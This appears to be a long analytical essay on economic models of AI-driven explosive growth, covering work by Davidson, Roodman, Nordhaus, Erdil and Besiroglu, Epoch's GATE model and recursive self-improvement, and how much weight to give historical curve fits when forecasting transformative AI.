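In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers raises output by less and less. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI removes this limit. In the simplest case, machines can replace workers completely:

output = A × machines + B × workers

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5 and the economy puts 40% of its output into new machines, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year, ignoring wear. As machines come to outnumber workers, output growth approaches the same rate. If engineers also improve A by 5% a year, the stock is growing by about 33% a year after a decade, so growth is superexponential.

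Natural resources may slow this down. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income. Growth then settles at a steady rate:

growth rate = productivity growth ÷ (1 − share of income going to inputs that investment can expand)

Automation raises capital's share of income from about 33% to 95%. If productivity grows 1% a year, this raises economic growth from 1.5% to 20% a year. That would be transformative by Cotra's definition, but the model has no singularity, so it doesn't give a date. Automating research alone has a less certain effect and might leave growth rates bounded.

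Trammell and Korinek also argue that if machines could do all work, however expensive they were, rising wages would eventually make them worth building. That could take centuries, and Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities for their scenarios.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that AI could restore the old loop between people and ideas, with AI systems in place of people. He asked whether economics gave a strong reason to reject Cotra's estimates of a roughly 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100, and concluded that it didn't. His work therefore tests whether her dates are believable but doesn't produce its own.

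Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be. They leave out new ideas, so growth comes only from investing in AI workers and other capital. With figures for the American economy, growth passes 30% a year if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which computer hardware could match for around $15,000. The economy would then need to invest about 20% of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, the economy would have to invest everything it produced.

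The $15,000 figure assumes software as efficient as the brain, and the formula can't predict when anyone will write it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they judged those odds by weighing many arguments, not by calculating them from the equation.

### How much can the remaining tasks hold growth back?

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, with one worker on each, and every unit of output needs the same amount of all ten. AI then takes over nine of them at almost no cost. All ten workers can move to the last task, so output rises tenfold and then stops growing. More AI systems would add nothing, because the nine automated tasks are already being done as much as the economy can use.

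Real economies are more flexible, because people can use more of whatever becomes cheaper. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the proportions are fixed. At an elasticity of 0.6, making one task 10% cheaper relative to another raises its relative use by about 6%. The next table shows how far output could rise if AI did the automated tasks in unlimited amounts and displaced workers moved to the others.

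| Share of tasks automated | Output with fixed proportions | Output with an elasticity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 316 times |

This calculation leaves out capital, but it illustrates why economists disagree so much about bottlenecks. A modest change in flexibility raises the gain from tenfold to several hundredfold.

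A forecaster who knew exactly how tight the bottleneck was would still need to know how quickly AI would take over the other tasks. With fixed proportions, automating 90% of tasks adds about 26% a year to growth if it takes ten years, but less than 5% a year if it takes fifty. Once automation stops, growth again depends on progress in the remaining tasks.

### What did Davidson's reviewers object to?

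The economist Benjamin Jones thinks bottlenecks matter most. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. But corn became cheap as farming improved, and agriculture fell from about half of American output to a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year without making the whole economy grow faster.

He also doubts that more machines would help with every task. Self-driving cars could replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel would require new inventions. AI could help with these, but research needs experiments, and even a brilliant AI might have to wait years for someone to build a larger particle collider.

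Davidson replied that output could rise enormously before such limits mattered. Average output per person was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services. Raising everyone to that level would increase average output a hundredfold, and doing so in 18 years would require growth of about 30% a year. AI systems with expertise in medicine, law or teaching could also serve far more people without much new infrastructure.

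This is a fair reply to the claim that people would run out of things to want. It is less convincing about speed, because much of what rich people buy is land, buildings and other people's time, and cheap expert advice does not make these plentiful.

Benjamin Jones also rejects Davidson's use of history. Growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so Davidson suggests it might rise tenfold again, to 30%. Jones points out that the ratio depends on how slow ancient growth was, which nobody knows well. If it was 0.03%, growth rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% plausible. He thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agrees that the ratio is sensitive to the starting rate, but imagines an economist in 1600 using Jones's argument to dismiss growth of 3%.

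Another economist who reviewed the report pointed out that faster productivity growth need not lead to faster output growth. If wages rose by 10% a year, someone who started work at 21 would have four times their starting living standard by 35, and might retire or work 15 hours a week. People would also spend more of their income on whatever AI had not made cheap. This reviewer put the chance of explosive productivity growth at perhaps 20%, and of explosive GWP growth at close to zero. Davidson answered that billions of people are still poor enough to want much more, and the reviewer accepted that this might postpone the problem for a long time.

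AI could do nearly every job without GWP growth ever reaching 20% if people used most of the gains to work less. It would then be transformative by Karnofsky's definition but not by Cotra's.

### Epoch's GATE model

The research organisation Epoch AI tried to model the whole process from AI spending to economic growth in *GATE* (2025). Investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by software efficiency. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Output rises, and part of the increase goes back into AI.

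In GATE's default setting, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year once AI can do 50–70% of them (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*).

Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to matter more, so they added three restraints to their model: AI companies received only part of the benefit of their research, investors were unsure how far automation could go, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. With all three, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

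Growth in the model reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The model also puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of GWP and fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for the Stargate project.

Much of this gap may come from how GATE sets investment. In the model, a single planner invests whatever amount is best for consumers in the long run, whereas real companies face competitors, regulation and doubts about whether the technology will work. Adding some of these problems to the model reduced the first year's investment only from 24% to about 15% of GWP, and Potlogea and Ho aren't sure what explains the rest of the gap. GATE's default dates therefore describe a world that spends far more on AI than ours does. Epoch intended the model for qualitative lessons, and it seems much more useful for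 those than for predicting dates.

Users of GATE also have to choose how much effective compute full automation requires. Nobody has observed full automation, so this number is an assumption, and changing it can move the predicted date even if the rest of the model is right.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of automation in American economic data instead of predicting it from its inputs. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) begins with a model in which growth takes off if computers and software can easily replace other inputs, meaning that the elasticity of substitution is above 1. In one simulation, he set the elasticity at 1.25 and had capital improve by 10% a year, and growth became enormous after about 70 years. He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, so growth did not have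 to become infinite.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No |
| Capital receiving a rising share of income | Yes |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No |
| Computers, software and similar assets becoming a larger share of capital | Yes |
| Hidden productivity gains appearing in other industries | No |

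He used the two positive results to estimate dates. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. He estimated from the other result that the singularity was more than a century away.

These dates come from extending straight lines, a method Nordhaus calls primitive, and they depend heavily on the starting year. He found that capital's share had risen by only about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990. At that rate, it would take roughly 200 years to reach 80%.

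Nordhaus also tested for bottlenecks in what people buy, using 89 categories of American spending since 1929. Products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, consistent with Benjamin Jones's corn example. But this slowed overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The effect could be much larger if AI made some products almost free.

His data end in 2014 or 2015, before the recent growth of AI. He hoped economists would keep a running scoreboard, and repeating the tests would help check whether AI was already changing the economy. But they would be a poor early warning, because most of them respond only after businesses have adopted AI widely. The elasticity test has a different problem, because past data show how well past machines could replace workers, while the main question about AI is whether it will be able to replace them much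 more easily.

### Could AI research speed itself up first?

AI might improve quickly before most of the economy changes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow this loop.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. They multiply three responses:

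- how much more efficient AI software becomes when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, but if it is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. They set the first response at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. The third response is about 6.5 on their scale. The second response therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

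They have almost no direct evidence on the second response. As a rough check, they note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a more recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think even this is very likely too high, so the loop was probably not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be strengthening.

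The margin is narrower than it appears from these figures. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research inputs still only tripled, the first response would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. Two of the paper's authors, in a July 2026 note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

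Crossing the threshold would not settle when AI will transform the economy. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI research agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Progress may slow once the easy improvements are gone. AI could also become very good at improving software without becoming much better at the other work people do. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating "narrow" abilities, which feed back into AI research, from "broad" abilities, which raise economic output.

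*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related distinction between the share of research tasks AI can do and how much research it produces with a given amount of computing power. A model without that distinction implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. The paper objects that some number of first-year computer science students could then outdo Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher.

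Both papers use past growth rates to estimate how strong the loop is. Cunningham and colleagues suggest tracking its strength and "extrapolating when it might cross 1", which they call arguably the most important measurement to make. This is sensible, but it means fitting a curve to a short series of uncertain estimates.

### The curve fit returns one level down

A simple calculation shows how a causal model can turn trends in its inputs into a date. According to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Together these raise effective compute about 13.5-fold a year (4.5 × 3). The time until AI can automate most work is then:

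years = log(increase in effective compute needed) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The table also includes a slower case, in which companies stop increasing their computing power and only the software improves. The required increases are illustrative.

| Increase needed | Both trends continue | Only software improves |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 million-fold | 5.3 years | 12.6 years |
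| 1 billion-fold | 8.0 years | 18.9 years |

The columns differ in whether they assume a trend continues. Even the slower case may be too optimistic, because some software improvements seem to work only with more computing power. Spending also can't grow faster than the economy forever. Extrapolating computing power for a few years is still risky, though less so than extrapolating GWP for decades.

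Moving down a column changes how much computing automation would need. Estimating that requirement may be the harder problem, because better records of chips and spending cannot reveal it. Even a correct estimate would only date when AI could do the work. Companies might take years to adopt it, and governments might forbid some uses.

### What is gained by modelling the causes?

The economist who doubted explosive GWP growth illustrated why causes matter with his daughter's weight, which tripled in her first year. At that rate, she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed a little over 100. A basic understanding of how bodies develop gives a far better forecast than extrapolating the curve. Doctors have that understanding because they have seen many children grow up, but no economist has seen an economy automate most of its work.

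Causal models still have two advantages over a curve fitted to GWP. Researchers can track many of the inputs every few months instead of waiting a decade for another useful figure. They can also test separately the influences that a GWP curve combines into two or three numbers. For example, an engineer can check the cost of matching the brain's computing power while an economist studies bottlenecks, and neither needs the other's expertise.

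Forecasters can also use these models to estimate what would happen if the causes of growth changed. In GATE, for example, ending investment in AI would remove the source of further automation. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A forecaster could represent this smaller change as slower growth in computing power and calculate how much it would delay automation.

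Errors also show up sooner. GATE's investment figure for 2025 proved wrong by a huge margin within the year, and its growth figure for 2027 will be easy to check. Researchers can't always tell from such failures which assumption was wrong, as Potlogea and Ho found, but they have something specific to investigate two decades before anyone can check the date of 2047.

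## How much weight should the curve fits carry?

The curve fits should carry some weight on whether growth can accelerate again, but very little on when transformative AI will arrive. People disagree mainly about what the fits are good for. Some would almost ignore them, either because the smooth curve is an artefact of poor ancient data or because the process behind it ended when families became smaller. Others would give the curve modest weight as one model among several. A third group ignores the date and uses the record only as a reason not to dismiss rapid change. A reader commenting on the forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* took roughly this third view, describing the work as an outside check on the belief that AI will transform the world because it is unlike anything before it.

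### What a given weight does to a forecast

A forecaster who is unsure which model to trust can average their predictions, weighting each by the probability that it is the right guide:

chance of explosive growth = w × (chance from the curve) + (1 − w) × (chance from everything else)

The weight on the curve is w. According to Davidson, Roodman's model gives a 90% chance that growth passes 30% a year by 2063. The 95% range for Roodman's median date of infinity also ends in 2063, but that is a separate result. The table shows the total chance by 2063 for three values of w.

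| Weight on the curve | Total if everything else gives 0% | Total if everything else gives 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 23.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 34% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% |

The middle column is almost the same as the weight because the curve's forecast is so close to certain. A forecaster who gives the curve a weight of 20% gets 18 percentage points from it. Fitting the curve to 12,000 years of data does little more than change the 20 to 18, so the curve's contribution depends almost entirely on how the forecaster chose the weight.

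Models of steady growth have the opposite problem. Two statistical forecasts that Davidson looked at put average growth until 2100 at about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Growth of 30% would be more than 25 standard deviations away, so it is practically impossible under these forecasts. But the models assume that the long-run growth rate is constant, and Davidson points out that they would do so even if their data clearly showed an acceleration. Roodman's one-in-10⁶⁹ chance of never reaching infinity also comes largely from the form of his equation. Neither figure is a believable estimate of how likely explosive growth is, and that is a good reason to average over models instead of picking one.

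### Which past should an outside view use?

Roodman argues that the long record deserves some weight because a forecast is most accurate when it uses all the available information. He notes that Kahneman and Tversky's advice to add an outside view has since spread to project management and the forecasting of current affairs. He doesn't think a forecaster has to combine the two views with a formula like the one above.

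This is sensible advice, but it leaves open which past cases to use. *The Outside View isn't magic* makes this point about estimating how long a project will take. The estimator first has to find the right class of projects to compare it with, and after that the method looks a lot like ordinary induction or fitting a regression.

For world growth, much of this choice depends on where the record should start. Davidson refitted Roodman's model to seven series, the longest beginning in 10,000 BCE and the shortest in 1800. The model eventually projected explosive growth from all seven. The estimated chance of it by 2100 was above 50% if the data began in 1300 or earlier, but not if they began in 1600. When economists fit similar models only to data since 1950, projected growth typically slows until GWP levels off.

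An outside view can therefore support a forecast of either explosive growth or stagnation. Kahneman and Tversky's research gives a reason to look at history, but it can't show whether growth in the fourteenth century helps predict growth in the twenty-first.

### How much does slow growth count against the curve?

A forecaster can give each model a starting weight and revise it as evidence comes in. Suppose she gives Roodman's curve 30% and a rival model 70%, and then learns how slowly the economy has grown since 1990. If growth that slow is four times as likely under the rival, the odds change from 30:70 to 30:280. The curve's weight falls to 30 ÷ 310, or about 10%, and its contribution to the chance of explosive growth by 2063 falls from 27 percentage points to about 9.

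The factor of four is only an example, but Davidson's report contains enough for a rough check. In 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019, actual GWP fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of what the model predicted from earlier data. Suppose the predictions follow a bell curve and all four figures were at the 25th percentile. A rival model with the same spread, but centred on what actually happened, would make each figure about 1.25 times as likely, or all four together about 2.5 times as likely. If the rival's predictions were also twice as precise, the combined factor would be about 40.

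Both calculations make the rival look better than it should, because they centre it on figures that were already known. They also treat the four figures as independent, so the evidence is weaker if slow decades tend to come in runs. Four seems a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it.

Davidson also compares the recent slowdown with older ones. Between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, growth was consistently slower than in the previous thousand years, but the economy grew only 1.7-fold during that slowdown. Since 1970 it has grown 5.4-fold without the expected acceleration. Because the economy has grown so much more during the recent slowdown, despite the much shorter time, he takes it as weak evidence that something systematic has changed. The pattern is stronger in the richest countries, where output or income has risen 10- to 15-fold over more than a century with little sign of acceleration.

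This evidence is easy to count twice. Most people who choose a weight today know that growth has been slow, so their 30% may already include the update.

It also matters which rival theory gains the weight that the curve fits lose. If the rival is that growth will stay near 3% forever, explosive growth becomes less likely. But if the rival is that growth accelerates only while extra output leads to extra workers, we should expect a slowdown after the demographic transition, and AI that could replace workers might end it. Davidson prefers this second explanation. On his view, the slow decades are a strong reason to distrust the date of 2047 but only a weak reason to doubt that AI could cause explosive growth.

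### How Davidson weighs the curve

Davidson compares three stories about this century. In the standard story, income per person in rich countries keeps growing at about 2% a year, or more slowly. In the explosive growth story, the long acceleration continues. In the ignorance story, we don't really know why growth sped up or why it has since been steady, so we should neither expect nor rule out another acceleration.

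Judging only by the data, he would give some weight to both of the first two stories. He would favour the standard story for the near future, because recent data are better, and give more weight to the explosive story over longer periods.

Growth theory then changes his view of both. Many models that try to explain technological progress produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value. With a slightly different value, growth either explodes or fades away. Davidson gives about 75% probability to theories like Charles Jones's, which avoid this problem by tying steady growth to a growing population. Since population growth is slowing, these theories imply that income growth will slow too. He also concludes that, after the demographic transition, the explosive curve can be trusted only if AI can replace human workers.

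Even without this theory, he thinks Roodman's dates are too early, partly because the model predicted growth of about 7% by 2020. His alternative, the "growth multiplier" model, starts from the growth rate of recent decades, about 3.5%. It divides history into periods in which GWP rose by 60% and records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To project the future, it picks one of these past changes at random, applies it to the current growth rate, and repeats.

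On average, growth has risen by about 40% each time GWP doubled. If it rose by exactly that much with each doubling after 2019, when it was 3.5%, it would be 4.9% after one doubling and 6.9% after two. It would pass 30% after seven doublings, in about 2084. Davidson's simulations give a similar median but a very wide range. In one version, he gives older data less weight, so a figure from 1820 counts about half as much as one from 2000.

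| Model | 10% chance of 30% growth by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's | 2033 | 2044 | 2063 |
| Growth multiplier, all data equal | 2035 | 2082 | 2870 |
| Growth multiplier, older data count less | 2036 | 2093 | Never reaches 90% |

The early dates hardly change, but the late ones move by centuries or disappear. In the last version, 15% of simulated futures never reach explosive growth. If a forecaster gave this version a 20% weight, it would add between 2 and 10 percentage points to their total probability by 2063, instead of the 18 from Roodman's curve.

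Davidson thinks that his model is too cautious, because it treats every slow period as the new normal, and that the truth is probably somewhere between the two. This is a fair way to use the long record, if it should be used at all. But the median now falls anywhere from the 2040s to the 2090s, which is too wide a range to date the arrival of transformative AI.

### Where do the 10% and 30% figures come from?

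People can correctly quote Davidson as giving explosive growth this century either "at least 10%" or about 30%. The first is the lower bound in his blog post, and the second is his best estimate, from an appendix to the full report. He adds that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60%, and that only "more than 10%" is robust. (The appendix also uses a slightly different definition, under which income per person has to grow by more than 30% a year for over a decade.)

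The appendix explains how Davidson arrived at the higher figure.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any job that a top-quality person could do remotely | 45% |
| AI like this tends to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| All three | 27% |
| Explosive growth happens without such AI (2% of the remaining 55%) | 1% |
| Total | 28%, which he rounds to 30% |

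Davidson's 45% is a weighted average of three sources about AI, and Roodman's date is not one of them. Davidson gives most weight to Cotra's estimates of when the necessary computing power will be affordable, and the rest to a survey of AI experts and his own comparison of AI with past technologies.

The growth record affects his total mainly through the 80%. He chose that figure partly because theories in which ideas drive growth offer a simple explanation of the long acceleration and predict that AI workers would restart it. If a sceptic rejected this explanation and cut the 80% to 60%, the total would fall from 28% to about 21%.

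The evidence about AI makes a much bigger difference. The estimates Davidson consulted for 2080 run from 4%, the low end of his comparison with past technologies, to 90%, the high end of Cotra's range. Putting those figures into the first row gives totals of about 4% and 54%. Davidson chose the 45% figure in 2021, and AI's progress since then would probably lead him to raise it.

He also gives about 8% to growth in income per person that exceeds 5% a year for at least two decades without becoming explosive, 25% to growth near its recent rate, and 40% to slower growth. So although he takes explosive growth very seriously, he thinks a slowdown is more likely.

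### Can a very small weight still dominate?

A small weight on the curve has much more influence if the forecaster averages the size of the economy instead of the chance of an explosion. Roodman notes that random shocks typically make extremely high values more likely in his distribution for future GWP. A few outcomes thousands of times larger than the rest can determine the average even if they are very improbable.

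At 3% growth, GWP would be about $160 trillion at the start of 2046. On the curve Roodman fitted to his data, it would be $30.7 quadrillion. A forecaster who gives the curve 1% weight and the 3% projection 99% gets an average of about $470 trillion, two-thirds of it from the curve. A year later the curve reaches infinity, so the average is infinite for any weight above zero. Someone could argue from this that the fits should dominate long-term planning even if they are almost certainly wrong.

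The least believable part of the model then determines the answer. Nobody, including Roodman, thinks that output will be infinite. If physical or social limits kept GWP below $1 quadrillion in 2046, the same 1% weight would raise the average by only about $8 trillion. The result therefore depends on where the limit is, which the historical data don't show. An average of GWP is also a poor measure of what matters, because the first doubling of a poor family's income helps them far more than the tenth.

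A more modest version of the argument is sound. A small chance of an enormous change can justify preparing for it, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. But the chance has to be believable, and a model given 1% weight can't add more than one percentage point to that chance.

### What can the growth record add to forecasts about AI?

The growth record is most useful for judging whether growth can accelerate again. In the data Davidson uses, growth first exceeded 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Anyone who had assumed growth would stay within its past range would have been wrong both times. The figure for 1400 is doubtful, but the industrial revolution is enough to show that growth can exceed its past range.

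Past accelerations in growth are a useful correction to some expert opinion, even without a curve fitted to them. Christensen and colleagues (2018) surveyed economists about average growth in income per person until 2100. The mean answer was about 2.1% a year, and none of the economists gave even a 10% chance of more than 6%. But the researchers showed them growth data only for 1900–2000 and did not ask about explosive growth or AI. The economists rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. An economist who is confident in such a forecast only because growth was steady in the twentieth century should be less confident after looking at nineteenth-century growth.

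The growth record gives only indirect support for the idea that AI would cause explosive growth, through the historical feedback loop between people and ideas. Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century at just 2% if AI that can replace workers doesn't arrive in time, though he thinks 5–10% would also be reasonable. So past accelerations alone don't lead him to expect another one soon. Arguments about automation matter more for judging AI's role. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to AI-driven explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. They found none decisive, but also thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

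The fits add very little on timing. Davidson suggests that someone who expects to wait three decades for AI that can speed up growth should delay the growth multiplier's dates by about the same amount, which moves the median to around 2110. The forecaster then has to supply AI's arrival date as an input to the growth model, and has to base it on evidence about AI itself. In 2021 that evidence was mostly surveys and estimates of computing costs. Forecasters can now also use direct measurements of what AI systems can do, such as METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

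A growth model might still help estimate how soon explosive growth would follow once AI could replace workers. Davidson found that in the models he studied the delay could be a few decades. He personally expects it to be only years, for reasons he doesn't give in the report. The historical curve can't settle this either, because it describes an economy of human workers.

A weight of a few percent on Roodman's curve seems generous for dating transformative AI. The growth process it describes has probably changed, its recent predictions were too high, and evidence about AI bears on the question much more directly. At a 5% weight, the curve would add at most 4.5 percentage points to the chance of explosive growth by 2063, far less than the uncertainty in Davidson's own estimate.
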